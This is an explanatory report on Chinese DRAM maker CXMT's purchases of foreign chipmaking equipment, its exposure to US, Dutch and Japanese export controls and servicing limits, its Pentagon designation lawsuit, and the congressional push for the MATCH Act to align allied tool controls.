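# CXMT's purchases of chipmaking equipment and the allied dispute over tool controls

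## CXMT, the machines that make memory chips, and the rules on selling them

ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) is China's largest maker of DRAM, the fast working memory of computers, phones and servers, and the fourth-largest in the world. DRAM is its only product line. Its plants depend largely on machines from American, Dutch and Japanese suppliers, and all three governments restrict what those suppliers may sell to Chinese chipmakers. The restrictions differ in which machines they cover and in how much they limit maintenance of machines already delivered. The Pentagon lists CXMT as a Chinese military company, but the US Commerce Department, which controls exports, has left it off its trade blacklist.

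Zhu Yiming, who is still the chairman, founded CXMT in May 2016 in Hefei, the capital of Anhui province in eastern China. In 2019 its first plant was producing about 20,000 wafers per month. Wafers are the silicon discs on which chips are made, and a plant's capacity is usually measured in wafers per month. In mid-2025 the company was on course to reach about 240,000 a month by the end of the year. It had 4% of the world DRAM market in the second quarter of 2025, when Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron together held more than 90%. CXMT's share had reached about 10% by September 2026.

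CXMT had revenue of $37.9 billion and net income of $18.6 billion in the first nine months of 2026, thanks to higher DRAM prices and larger output. Its shares began trading in Shanghai on 27 July 2026, opening at 49.50 yuan against an issue price of 8.66. Investors linked to the Hefei government own 36.8% of the company, and a national chip fund held a further 8.7% before the listing, although the prospectus names no controlling shareholder. With profits this large, export controls are likely to limit CXMT's purchases of foreign machines more than money does.

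### How a DRAM chip takes shape

A DRAM chip stores each bit in a cell made of one transistor and one capacitor. The presence or absence of a small electric charge in the capacitor represents a one or a zero. The transistor is a switch that connects the capacitor to the wires for reading and writing. The charge leaks away within a fraction of a second, so the chip has to keep reading and rewriting every cell.

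The difficulty is shrinking the capacitor, which must hold enough charge for the chip to detect even though each new generation has less area for it. Manufacturers therefore build it upwards, and in a modern cell it is a cylinder dozens of times taller than it is wide.

Chipmakers shape the wafer mainly with three kinds of machine. Lithography scanners print the pattern by shining ultraviolet light through a mask onto a light-sensitive coating on the wafer. Etch machines then remove material wherever the pattern leaves the wafer exposed, which makes the deep, narrow holes for the capacitors. Deposition machines add thin films, sometimes one layer of atoms at a time, including the electrodes and insulator that line those holes. A wafer goes through this cycle many times before it is finished.

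A different company leads in each step. ASML of the Netherlands dominates lithography. It is the main maker of immersion DUV machines, which print with deep ultraviolet light through a film of water, and the only maker of EUV machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light to print finer patterns. Lam Research of the United States is strongest in etch, particularly for memory, and its rivals include Tokyo Electron of Japan. Two other American companies, Applied Materials and KLA, lead in deposition and in the inspection tools that find defects between steps, respectively.

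Chinese toolmakers are a long way behind foreign ones. *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, puts their share of the equipment that customers in China bought in 2023 at 9.6% by value. The research firm Bernstein put it at 15%. Almost everything they sold was for older generations of chip.

DRAM depends more on lithography than flash memory, which keeps data when the power is off. Flash makers now stack their cells hundreds of layers deep, so they can add capacity by depositing more layers and etching deeper holes while the printed pattern stays fairly coarse. DRAM cells still lie side by side in a single plane, so manufacturers have to print them smaller to fit more on a chip.

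The finest half-pitch (half the distance from one line to the next) that an immersion DUV machine can print in one exposure is about 39 nanometres. This limit is roughly a process factor times the wavelength of the light, divided by the numerical aperture of the lens. The machine uses light of 193 nanometres and a lens with an aperture of 1.35, and the figure assumes a process factor of about 0.27, near the practical minimum.

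Chipmakers get below this by coating the sides of each printed line with a thin film and then removing the line, which leaves two lines in place of one. One round of doubling brings the half-pitch to a little over 19 nanometres. A second round brings it lower, but adds more deposition and etch steps and more chances of error. EUV machines, which CXMT's larger rivals use, reach about 13 nanometres in one exposure. Zhu reportedly visited ASML in 2018 to discuss buying some, but they cannot be exported to China, so CXMT has to rely on immersion DUV and a great deal of etch and deposition.

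### What the three governments allow

For decades the United States let China buy older chipmaking tools and kept the newest for its allies. CSIS notes that a government review stated this policy outright in 2002. The present controls began in July 2019, when US officials persuaded the Dutch government to cancel the export licence for an EUV machine bound for SMIC, China's most advanced maker of processors.

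In October 2022 the Commerce Department issued much broader rules that apply to China as a whole. US companies now need a licence to send certain advanced tools to any Chinese plant. They also need one to send any US item, even a spare part, to an advanced-node facility, meaning a plant that makes chips beyond a set technical threshold. Under a separate provision, US citizens and companies need a licence to support production at such a facility, wherever the equipment comes from.

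For DRAM, the threshold of October 2022 was a half-pitch of 18 nanometres or less. That is just beyond what an immersion machine can reach with a single round of doubling. The number was also easy to argue over, because chipmakers name their generations in nanometres without any common way of measuring them. In December 2024 the Commerce Department replaced it with quantities that an outsider can check by opening a chip: a memory cell smaller than 0.0019 square micrometres, or a density above 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre. In January 2025 it tightened both. A DRAM chip now counts as advanced if it meets any one of these tests:

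- a memory cell area of less than 0.0026 square micrometres
- a memory density greater than 0.20 gigabits per square millimetre
- more than 3,000 through-silicon vias per die, the vertical wires that connect stacked chips in the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) used beside AI processors

The change between December and January was larger than it looks. A DRAM cell of the usual layout takes up about six times the square of the half-pitch. At 18 nanometres that is 0.0019 square micrometres, so the December figure restated the old threshold as a cell area. The January figure corresponds to a half-pitch of nearly 21 nanometres.

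The December density test covered 16-gigabit chips with a die smaller than 56 square millimetres, and the January test raised that threshold to 80. CXMT's 16-gigabit DDR5 chip, which went on sale around the start of 2025, measures about 67 square millimetres according to the analysis firm TechInsights, or roughly 0.24 gigabits per square millimetre. The chip was therefore not covered by the December test but is covered by the January one.

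The test applies to the building where production takes place, so a company can be barred from buying tools for an advanced line in one building but allowed to buy them for an older line in another. CSIS noted that US toolmakers could still legally support China's older-generation plants as of November 2024. The Commerce Department publishes no list of the buildings that count as advanced, so nobody outside the trade can be certain which of CXMT's plants US suppliers may sell to.

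The December 2024 package also extended the Foreign Direct Product Rule to more chipmaking tools. Under this rule, Washington claims licensing power over foreign-made goods that contain or derive from US technology. The package exempted exports from the Netherlands and Japan on the understanding that those countries run their own controls. Dutch and Japanese controls are based on lists of machines. A Dutch or Japanese company needs a licence if its product is on the list, and the authorities decide case by case. Neither country has an equivalent of the US provision on people. The table compares the three systems, using rules adopted up to April 2025.

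| | United States | Netherlands | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | Licence required; no sales to China | Licence required; none granted for China | No Japanese maker; licence for some supporting tools |
| Immersion DUV lithography | Left mainly to Dutch and Japanese licensing | Licence for newer models since September 2023, and for ASML's older 1970i and 1980i since September 2024 | Licence for the more precise scanners since July 2023 |
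| Etch, deposition and inspection | Licence for listed tools anywhere in China, and for any US item bound for an advanced-node facility | Licence for some deposition tools since September 2023 and some inspection tools since April 2025 | Licence for listed tools since July 2023, as part of a list of 23 types |
| Servicing | No support for advanced-node facilities without a licence; older plants open | Licence for parts, software and technology specific to listed machines | Licence for technology specific to listed machines |

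The allies' control lists allow some sales and servicing that US rules restrict. If an etch tool is not on Japan's list, its Japanese maker can sell it to an advanced DRAM plant and send engineers to keep it running, while an American competitor would need a licence for both. US toolmakers have complained about this since 2022, and the MATCH Act, a bill before Congress in 2026, is meant to make the allies close the gap.

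### A military company that toolmakers may still supply

Press reports often confuse two US lists that matter to CXMT. The company is on the Pentagon's Section 1260H list, which names "Chinese military companies" operating in the United States. It is not on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which names organisations that need a licence to receive US goods and technology.

That list has little direct effect on sales of chipmaking machines. Its main legal effect, since 30 June 2026, is to bar the Pentagon from contracting with listed companies or firms they control. It is not a sanctions list and does not forbid Americans to do business with the companies on it, as Mondaq's *US Department of War Expands Section 1260H List* explains. The damage to a company's reputation can be greater than the legal effect, and CXMT hopes to sell in the American market one day.

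The Pentagon first listed CXMT in January 2025. AJOT's *US adds Tencent, CATL to list of Chinese firms* names the company among that month's additions, and CXMT's court complaint gives the same date. Some accounts give June 2026 instead, a confusion that arose because the Pentagon announced an updated list without CXMT on 13 February 2026 and withdrew it the same day. The list it issued on 10 June was almost identical to the withdrawn one, but DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, found one notable difference, which was that CXMT and the flash maker YMTC were still on it.

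The Pentagon's stated ground for listing CXMT as a Chinese military company is thin. The Federal Register's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026) gives CXMT one sentence, which alleges both direct and indirect ties to the Chinese industry ministry and an indirect tie to the state-asset regulator, the body that holds the central government's stakes in state companies. CXMT's entry does not include the finding, made for Alibaba, BYD and many others, that the company contributes to "military-civil fusion", Beijing's policy of putting civilian technology to military use.

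CXMT sued the Pentagon on 28 August 2026 in the federal district court in Washington. AsiaOne's *Chinese memory chipmaker CXMT sues Pentagon over 'Chinese military company' designation* (2026) reported that in the complaint the company denies any affiliation with the Chinese military and calls the designation arbitrary and unsupported by evidence. CXMT also objects that the Pentagon never properly explained its change of mind between February and June. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's top DRAM maker CXMT sues Pentagon over its blacklisting*, the company also disputes the original basis for its listing, a claim that its memory was "military grade", and says its chips follow the ordinary civilian standard.

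CXMT sued at a favourable time, three weeks after the same court barred the Pentagon from enforcing its designation of WuXi AppTec, a biotechnology company. Ropes & Gray (2026) reported that the judge in that case found all three of the Pentagon's rationales factually deficient. Mark Shi, a Shanghai compliance lawyer quoted in *CXMT joins growing list of Chinese tech firms suing US Pentagon* (2026), said CXMT's case would test whether general ties to the industry ministry or the state-asset regulator are enough to make a company military-linked. Most large Chinese manufacturers have such ties. Hefei's stake would make it hard for CXMT to deny any connection with the state, so its better argument is that such a connection does not link it to the army.

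A victory in court would not change the rules on tools. Separately, Reuters' *Exclusive-US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek, more than 100 firms*, published in June 2026, reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that an interagency committee had approved adding CXMT to the Entity List in 2025, but that the administration held the entry back while it tried to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing. Entries for more than 100 other companies were also on hold.

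On 12 November, Shepardson (2026) reported in *Trump’s Commerce chief Lutnick criticized over chip exports after Nvidia CEO resignation* that the Commerce Department had posted no additions since October 2025, the longest such gap in more than a decade. The same day, Tom Cotton, the Republican chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, urged Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to bar CXMT from the US market and deny it American technology.

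Cotton's request followed many similar ones. In a letter of 12 May 2025, which Senator Schumer's office (2025) published, senators had asked Lutnick to put CXMT on the Entity List and apply the Foreign Direct Product Rule to it. Two members of the House made a similar request in the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar, Whitesides to Secretary Lutnick*, citing the Pentagon's designation and the company's role in military-civil fusion. If the court hearing the lawsuit strikes down the designation, advocates of an Entity List entry would lose the first of these reasons, and the Pentagon's notice does not make the military-civil fusion finding that underlies the second.

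Adding CXMT to the Entity List would affect its older plants most. American suppliers already need a licence to sell to an advanced-node facility, and a listing would extend that requirement to US goods, including spare parts, for every site CXMT owns. How far the restriction went beyond that would depend on its wording. When the Commerce Department listed SMIC in December 2020, it singled out items needed only for chips of 10 nanometres and below, and SMIC continued to buy other equipment. The senators' version would also apply the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which could extend the licence requirement to machines and parts made outside the United States.

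## What CXMT has bought and how long it would last without foreign servicing

American politicians often accuse Chinese chipmakers of stockpiling foreign tools. Companies stockpile when they buy machines or parts before production requires them, usually for fear that they will not be able to buy them later. But a growing company also buys a lot of equipment, and has to order some of it early because toolmakers can take many months to deliver a machine. A large equipment bill is therefore weak evidence of stockpiling. Machines that stay unused would be better evidence, as would a stock of spare parts that grows faster than the plants it serves.

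### CXMT's accounts

CXMT has published enough data for a partial test. Its figures for 2022 to mid-2025 appear in the draft prospectus for its share sale, *首次公开发行股票并在科创板上市招股说明书* (2025), and in its answers to questions from the Shanghai stock exchange, *关于长鑫科技集团股份有限公司首次公开发行股票并在科创板上市预先审阅申请文件的问询函的回复* (2025).

CXMT books the cost of new machines and buildings as construction in progress. It moves a machine's cost to fixed assets only when the whole production line is ready for use, so machines still in their crates would remain under construction in progress. Deposits on future deliveries would appear as prepayments, and spare parts as inventory. The table gives these items in billions of yuan. Its first two rows cover CXMT's three main production lines, two in Hefei and one in Beijing.

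| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | First half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spent on lines under construction | 48.6 | 51.8 | 73.6 | 20.5 |
| Brought into service | 38.6 | 27.0 | 84.1 | 29.6 |
| Construction in progress at end of period | 26.6 | 51.5 | 41.2 | 32.3 |
| Prepayments for equipment and engineering | 5.0 | 3.9 | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| Stock of raw materials and spare parts | 4.1 | 6.1 | 8.1 | 8.0 |

From 2022 to 2024 CXMT spent 174 billion yuan (about $25 billion) on these lines, including buildings. 2023 looks most like a year of stockpiling, because CXMT spent nearly 25 billion yuan more than the value of the assets it brought into service, and construction in progress almost doubled. Japan and the Netherlands introduced their licensing rules in July and September of that year, so the timing fits a rush to buy.

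However, CXMT was also fitting out two new lines at the time. In 2024 it brought 84.1 billion yuan of buildings and machines into service, more than the entire backlog from 2023, so any machines it bought early probably did not sit unused for long.

Prepayments also fell, although a company ordering far ahead would normally pay more in deposits. CXMT says they fell because suppliers were delivering the machines and its plants were nearing their planned capacity. It told the exchange that its core equipment had long run at more than 85% of capacity, and that it bought less production equipment in early 2025 because it already had most of what the lines needed. CXMT made these statements while trying to sell shares, though its bankers and accountants inspected a sample of the machines and looked for idle ones.

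The evidence that CXMT stockpiled is stronger for parts and materials, because the company admits it. CXMT wrote that it had built up stocks of important raw materials, beyond its normal policy, to protect itself against supply problems. It counts spare parts as raw materials, and most of the stock that was more than a year old was parts for maintaining machines, including quartz parts.

The stock doubled between the end of 2022 and the end of 2024, but purchases nearly doubled too. The supplier figures in the same document imply that CXMT bought about 6.8 billion yuan of raw materials in 2022 and 12.2 billion in 2024. Its stock was therefore worth about seven months of purchases at the end of 2022 and eight months at the end of 2024, which is a comfortable reserve.

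CXMT's filings replace its suppliers' names with letters, so they do not link it to any particular toolmaker. In 2024, "Supplier F" sold CXMT 1.01 billion yuan of spare parts, more than twice as much as in 2022, and "Supplier G" sold it 0.82 billion yuan of parts and deposition materials. But in the first half of 2025, neither was among its top five suppliers of raw materials, so each sold it less than 0.2 billion yuan.

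CXMT may have stocked up in 2024, or moved its orders to Chinese firms. The US rules of December 2024 and January 2025 may also have stopped some deliveries. But CXMT had not stopped dealing with Supplier G, which it was still paying in advance in early 2025.

CXMT has grown much faster since then. *China’s CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026) forecasts that it will add capacity for about 85,000 wafers per month in 2026, which takes a great many machines. At the briefing on its third-quarter results, chief executive Cao Kanyu attributed the rise in sales partly to higher capacity and said that CXMT's three plants were being used more fully (Zhang, 2026, *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings*). DRAM was so expensive in 2026 that leaving a working machine in storage would have cost CXMT a lot of revenue.

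The share sale in July brought in about 57.9 billion yuan. According to TrendForce, a market research firm, CXMT has assigned 7.5 billion to upgrading production lines, 13 billion to a newer generation of DRAM technology and 9 billion to research. When CXMT described the two upgrade projects to the exchange, it mentioned etch, deposition and cleaning, all on existing lines, but not lithography.

### What the toolmakers told Congress

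There is no public account of what CXMT has ordered from each toolmaker. Most of the evidence on purchases from abroad concerns Chinese chipmakers as a group, and for a long time it was limited. In 2023, press reports described Chinese companies buying more tools than they could use, but noted that there was little hard data.

Better data came in October 2025 from the House Select Committee on the CCP, which spent 11 months investigating Applied Materials, ASML, KLA, Lam Research and Tokyo Electron. All five gave the committee sales figures for their fiscal years 2022 to 2024 and part of 2025, which it assumed were accurate. It also compared each company's 30 largest customers in China.

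The five companies' sales to China came to $38 billion in 2024, 66% more than in 2022 and 39% of their combined worldwide revenue. The total covers machines and services for plants in China, so it probably includes sales to foreign-owned plants, such as the memory plants of Samsung and SK Hynix.

China accounted for 36% of ASML's sales revenue in 2024 and 59% of the lithography machines it sold. The committee's figures imply that China accounted for about 42% of Lam Research's sales and about $5.8 billion of Tokyo Electron's.

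The House Select Committee on the CCP names CXMT as a customer of four of the toolmakers, but does not give the amounts or identify the toolmaker that did not sell to it. Five companies on US restricted lists were among the 30 largest Chinese customers of every toolmaker. They were SMIC, YMTC and three firms that the committee links to Huawei, but not CXMT.

This understates the group's reach, because CXMT's Beijing plant belongs to a separate company, Changxin Jidian, which was not on any US list and bought from all five. Wang and colleagues note that CXMT owns only about 32% of that company but controls about 75% of the votes.

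CXMT accounted for at most roughly a quarter of the five toolmakers' $38 billion in Chinese sales, based on its accounts, which show that it spent about $10 billion on its lines in 2024. Its true share must be lower, since the $10 billion also paid for buildings and Chinese machines.

The committee writes of China's "vast stockpiles", but sales figures don't show whether a machine is in a warehouse or on a production line. The committee's most suggestive evidence of stockpiling is the sales of immersion lithography machines. China took 26% of the immersion machines that ASML sold in 2022, 45% in 2023 and 70% in 2024. Chinese orders for one older model, the 1980i, nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024, and the Dutch government began to require a licence for it in September 2024. Some buyers may have rushed to order before the rule took effect, but part of the increase surely came from Chinese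 buyers who could no longer get ASML's newer models and bought the 1980i instead. It is not known how many of these machines went to CXMT.

### What keeps a machine running

Production-line machines run day and night and need constant attention. According to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, ASML and Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff at their customers' plants to do preventive maintenance, calibrate the machines and swap parts.

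Calibration matters most in lithography, where the scanner has to place each layer within a few nanometres of the one below it. Heat and wear gradually shift the lenses and the stage that carries the wafer, so engineers keep measuring and correcting the errors. Etch and deposition machines drift too, and engineers have to adjust their gas flows, temperatures and electrical power regularly so that thousands of holes come out the same depth.

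An excimer laser produces the light in an immersion machine by firing electric discharges through a gas mixture thousands of times a second. The discharges wear down the electrodes and contaminate the gas, so the laser regularly needs fresh gas and occasionally needs new modules. The usual suppliers are Cymer, which ASML owns, and Gigaphoton of Japan.

In an etch machine, the plasma that cuts into the wafer also eats away at the inside of the chamber. Engineers have to replace the rings and liners around the wafer, as well as seals, valves and pumps. Many of the rings and liners are quartz, which is why CXMT has quartz parts in its stores.

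Software is a less immediate problem, since a machine will usually keep working without the latest update. But the toolmakers also supply the diagnostic programs that help engineers find faults, and repairs can take much longer without them.

Some repairs are too difficult to do inside the plant. ASML has a repair centre in Beijing, which the House Select Committee on the CCP says was undergoing a major upgrade in 2025. In 2023 and 2024 ASML applied several times for US licences to send items to its Chinese repair subsidiaries and to two chipmakers linked to Huawei. None of the applications the committee saw had been approved. Most of what ASML ships from the Netherlands needs no US licence, but the applications suggest some of its repair work in China depends on American items.

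### Would the machines fail within a year?

The MATCH Act would try to end this servicing at China's advanced plants, including CXMT's. ChinaTalk reports that some experts think all the machines there would be inoperable within a year, but it does not name the experts or give any failure rates. The committee says that without the toolmakers a chipmaker could not keep its lines "commercially competitive". This is a weaker claim, because a plant can lose money or waste wafers for a long time before it stops.

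The article gives reasons to doubt that the plants would suddenly stop. ASML and Tokyo Electron recruit most of their service engineers in China, and many are subcontractors. If the foreign companies left, Chinese chipmakers could hire the same people at higher pay. The specialists ASML flies in from the Netherlands and elsewhere for certain jobs would be harder to replace.

Parts are a bigger problem than people. Unauthorised suppliers already sell copies of many parts, and CXMT has its own stock of supplies, equal to about eight months of purchases. That stock includes chemicals, gases and blank wafers as well as spare parts, so its size is only a rough guide to how long the company could hold out. A machine can also stop because a single component is missing, and a company cannot know in advance which one. CXMT could take parts from one machine to repair another, but would lose some capacity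 each time.

CXMT plans for its machines to last much longer. It depreciates its core machines over eight years and told the exchange that it expects some to keep working after their depreciation ends between 2028 and 2032. CXMT is presumably assuming normal servicing.

### Etch and deposition

YMTC's experience is the closest test of how CXMT would fare without foreign servicing. US companies have needed a licence to service machines at Chinese plants making advanced chips since 2022, and YMTC was added to the Entity List that December. Yet three years later the House Select Committee on the CCP still described YMTC as China's largest maker of flash memory.

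YMTC stayed open for at least three years after losing routine American support, mostly for etch, deposition and inspection tools. Its experience is an imperfect test because Washington may have licensed some of the work, and Dutch and Japanese companies could keep servicing their own machines.

CXMT also has Chinese suppliers to turn to. Liao (2026), in *Inside CXMT’s Semiconductor Equipment Chain*, describes several of those around the company:

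- NAURA sells etch, deposition and heat-treatment machines. In 2025 its revenue from etch and from deposition was more than 10 billion yuan each.
- AMEC specialises in etch. Its latest machines can cut holes 90 times deeper than they are wide, which is the kind of work that DRAM capacitors demand.
- Hwatsing makes machines that polish the wafer flat between steps.
- ACM Research Shanghai makes cleaning machines.

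Some of these companies have a financial interest in CXMT's success. China Daily's *Chinese chipmaker sets Shanghai IPO price* (2026) lists AMEC and the toolmaker Piotech among the strategic investors in CXMT's share sale.

CXMT told the exchange that its main equipment suppliers changed little from 2022 to 2024, but that in 2025 both the amount it bought from Chinese suppliers and their share of its purchases rose sharply. It gave no percentages. Since its total equipment purchases fell in the first half of 2025, its purchases from foreign toolmakers probably fell by more than the total did. The committee puts domestic toolmakers' share of the Chinese market at 14% in 2023, up from 6% in 2020.

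Before a chipmaker can replace a foreign machine with a Chinese one, even one that is technically good enough, it has to run trial wafers, compare the results and adjust the production steps before and after the machine. Liao stresses that toolmakers learn to make reliable machines only by going through this process repeatedly on a real production line. ChinaTalk judges Chinese etch and deposition tools to be at or near the level that advanced chips require. However, they might process fewer wafers an hour, and Chinese toolmakers could not quickly replace whole fleets of Tokyo Electron machines.

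Liao also identifies weak spots, including inspection and high-end components. A lack of good inspection tools would do gradual damage, because a plant cannot easily correct defects it cannot find. CXMT may already have such problems. Wang and colleagues suspect that the yield (the share of chips that work) of its current generation is below the 85 to 90% normal for a mature process, and suggest that limited equipment is one reason.

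If foreign servicing ended, CXMT could probably keep most of its etch and deposition machines running for several years while it gradually replaced them, but the machines would break down more often and yields would fall.

### Lithography

CXMT is most exposed in lithography. Caixin Global's *Big Questions Loom as China's Memory Chipmakers Prepare Blockbuster IPOs* (2026) singles out its reliance on imported lithography machines as a risk for investors. ASML has about 83% of the world market, and the House committee found in October 2025 that China had not yet produced a commercially viable DUV machine.

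If Cymer and Gigaphoton stopped supplying light sources for immersion machines, Beijing RSLaser, a Chinese maker of excimer lasers, might be able to replace them. The optics would be much harder to replace. ASML gets its lenses and mirrors from a single company, Carl Zeiss SMT of Germany, and has said it would effectively have to cease business if Zeiss could not supply it for a prolonged period. The House Select Committee on the CCP notes that Chinese toolmakers have no optics of similar quality.

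The scanner also works alongside a machine that coats each wafer with light-sensitive material and develops the pattern after exposure. Tokyo Electron makes these machines, and Liao lists them among China's remaining weak spots. CXMT could therefore have trouble printing wafers even if its scanners were working properly.

The prediction of failure within a year is most believable for lithography scanners, but even there it probably describes the worst case, in which CXMT can get neither parts nor skilled engineers. With a stock of parts, former ASML staff and some scanners to strip for components, CXMT could keep part of its fleet running longer. Output would still fall, because every layer of a chip goes through lithography and a plant can finish only as many wafers as its scanners can print. ChinaTalk says losing ASML's machines could end advanced chipmaking in China for some years.

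Chinese firms are developing a replacement, but it is hard to say how close it is. By late 2025 SMIC was reportedly testing a prototype DUV machine from Yuliangsheng, a subsidiary of the state-owned toolmaker SiCarrier. Manufacture of a Chinese immersion machine reportedly began in July 2026.

Before CXMT could rely on a Chinese scanner, it would need evidence that the machine can align layers accurately and print wafers quickly, week after week. This is especially hard for DRAM, because CXMT prints its finest patterns near the limit of immersion lithography. The scanner might be good enough for the coarser layers first, which would free ASML's machines for the finer ones.

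## The US dispute with the Netherlands and Japan over sales and servicing

How soon CXMT has to rely on a Chinese scanner depends mainly on the Dutch and Japanese governments. Only the Netherlands and Japan export immersion scanners, which are made by the Dutch company ASML and its much smaller Japanese rival, Nikon. The United States has spent almost four years trying to bring both countries' controls on chipmaking tools into line with its own, and in December 2026 Congress was close to doing so by law.

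### What the allies agreed to

On 27 January 2023, US, Dutch and Japanese officials met in Washington and agreed to restrict exports of advanced chipmaking tools to China. They published no text and at first barely acknowledged the agreement. The Netherlands and Japan then wrote their own rules, neither of which mentions China.

Japan's list, the broader of the two, took effect 177 days after the Washington meeting, and the Dutch list after 217 days. Neither government adopted the American restriction on supplying advanced-node facilities, so CXMT could still buy any unlisted Dutch or Japanese tool.

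In March 2024 Alan Estevez, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department, said publicly that the US was pressing its allies to stop servicing certain tools in China. His main concern was key components, not repairs that Chinese engineers could do themselves. In June he raised the matter with the Dutch and Japanese governments. According to press reports, he wanted tighter limits on ASML and Tokyo Electron and drew particular attention to Chinese plants developing HBM. The reports named CXMT as one of the companies working on it.

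The Netherlands made a partial concession that September by extending its licensing requirements to two older immersion models. Press reports suggested the government would also let some of ASML's servicing licences lapse, but it did not ban servicing.

Japan seems to have conceded less on servicing, and it was also under pressure from Beijing. In September 2024 the press reported that Chinese officials had threatened severe economic retaliation if Japan further restricted sales and servicing. Toyota reportedly feared losing its supply of critical minerals.

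Washington had threatened to apply the Foreign Direct Product Rule to both countries, but it exempted them in December 2024. It added 140 companies to the Entity List that month, but not CXMT. The omission suited Tokyo Electron, which supplied at least CXMT's Beijing plant. In February 2025 the Trump administration raised the issue of servicing with both allies again, apparently without success.

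### How the MATCH Act would work

Members of both parties introduced the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* in April 2026. A draft dated 27 March would ban certain tools throughout China and impose a much wider ban on supplying certain plants (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

The countrywide ban covers all immersion DUV machines, however old or imprecise. It also covers etch and deposition tools for the through-silicon vias in HBM, cryogenic etch tools, and cobalt deposition tools. Officials would have to add any other tool that China does not yet make in high volume at a standard close to the market leader's. Existing foreign-owned plants in China, such as those of Samsung and SK Hynix, are exempt.

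The ban on plants would affect CXMT most. It applies to any facility that CXMT owns or controls, or has ever owned or controlled, whatever the facility makes. It also covers affiliates, so it would include the company behind the Beijing plant. CXMT's older lines would therefore lose their current access to American tools.

Suppliers could not send these plants anything that Washington can bring under its export rules. That includes foreign goods with any controlled American content and foreign goods containing a chip designed or made with American technology. Nearly all modern chipmaking machines and many spare parts fit this description.

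Servicing would need a licence, which officials would refuse as a matter of policy. The definition of servicing includes remote help, software updates, training and advice on good maintenance practice, so CXMT could not avoid the restriction by having its own engineers do the work while ASML's staff guided them by video.

The same ban covers Chinese toolmakers' own facilities. NAURA and AMEC, which CXMT would rely on for replacement machines, would lose access to foreign components, a known weakness of the Chinese industry.

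The binding part of the bill's March draft refers to five Chinese chipmakers. It names Huawei and Hua Hong, and includes SMIC, CXMT and YMTC by citing an earlier defence law that restricts US government purchases of their chips. A non-binding preamble names all five, plus ten Chinese toolmakers. A later analysis lists only three chipmakers. The bill may have been amended, or the analysis may include only the companies in the earlier law.

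The draft sets a timetable that starts when the bill becomes law:

- **Day 60:** officials give Congress a list of the tools and plants that the bans cover.
- **Day 90:** they report which allies have not adopted matching controls.
- **Day 150:** they publish tighter rules for American tools, and either certify that all the allies have aligned or list those that have not.
- **Day 180:** they certify that all the banned sales and servicing need an American or allied licence, under a policy of denial.

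If any ally has not aligned its controls with those of the US, US officials must extend US control to the tools that ally exports. They can claim jurisdiction over the whole machine, as under the Foreign Direct Product Rule, or restrict the use of essential components that they already control. For ASML's machines, they could start with the light sources, which ASML's subsidiary Cymer makes in California.

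The bill would let the administration extend the 150-day deadline once, by up to 90 days, if an ally is taking concrete steps to align. The timetable would still be tight, because Japan and the Netherlands took longer than 150 days to bring in the much narrower rules of 2023, which they had already agreed to. If the president signed the bill on 31 December 2026, the deadline would be 30 May 2027.

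Officials may lift the US controls on an ally's exports once that ally adopts its own, and the whole act expires after five years.

### Into the defence bill

The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the MATCH Act on 22 April 2026. Few bills of this kind get their own vote in both chambers, so supporters looked for a larger bill to attach it to. Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that by July supporters were trying to add it and two other export-control measures to the annual defence bill, and that Beijing had denounced the move.

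Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. The House and the Senate each prepare a version, negotiators merge them, and both chambers then vote on the result. By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed their versions, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026).

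The bill gained support in November. Stanciuc (2026), in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, attributes this to reports linking Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang, to a businesswoman whom US officials suspect of spying for China.

Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, which oversees export controls, first signalled support for the export-control bills on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Faisal, in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026), describes Scott as the last lawmaker whose approval the plan needed, and expected the merged text within days.

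No final text had appeared by 7 December. Negotiators could still change the list of companies, the deadline or the scope of the servicing ban, so any bill Congress passes may differ from the March draft.

*美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (葉, 2026) reports that, according to a senior European official, the White House responded to EU complaints by saying that Congress was acting on its own. But if the measure made it into the final text of the defence bill, the president could stop it only by vetoing the entire bill.

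### Do the allied controls leak?

Supporters of the bill argue that the present arrangement costs American companies money without keeping machines out of China, because CXMT can buy from an allied supplier instead. Senator Pete Ricketts, who is leading the effort, says keeping advanced tools out of China is necessary to stop it from building its own chip industry.

Maroš Šefčovič, the EU's trade commissioner, replied on 30 November that European controls were "effective" and that there was "no leakage", according to Euronews' *EU pushes back against US bid to dictate China trade policy* (2026). His reply does not really answer the supporters, who worry less about smuggling than about sales that Dutch and Japanese law permits. Chinese companies bought most of ASML's immersion machines in 2024 without needing to break any Dutch rules.

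A better reply is that the bill would require much more of the allies than the United States now requires of its own companies. American companies are still allowed to supply CXMT's older lines, and the administration has held back an Entity List entry that would have restricted those sales. The allies would have to cut off the whole company within months, although Washington has had the power to do so for years and has not used it.

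### The sovereignty objection

The Dutch government objects mainly that the bill would reach beyond US borders. Stanciuc quotes its foreign ministry as calling such measures "unacceptable between partners". Foreign minister Tom Berendsen made a similar point during talks in Beijing a week later, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch Foreign Minister in Beijing* (2026).

On 26 November Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, the foreign trade minister, told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to". He also warned that ASML might be unable to do business in China at all (Quell 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). That warning is slightly too strong, given the exemption for existing foreign-owned plants, but the draft bill gives US officials enough discretion to ban most of what ASML sells to Chinese companies.

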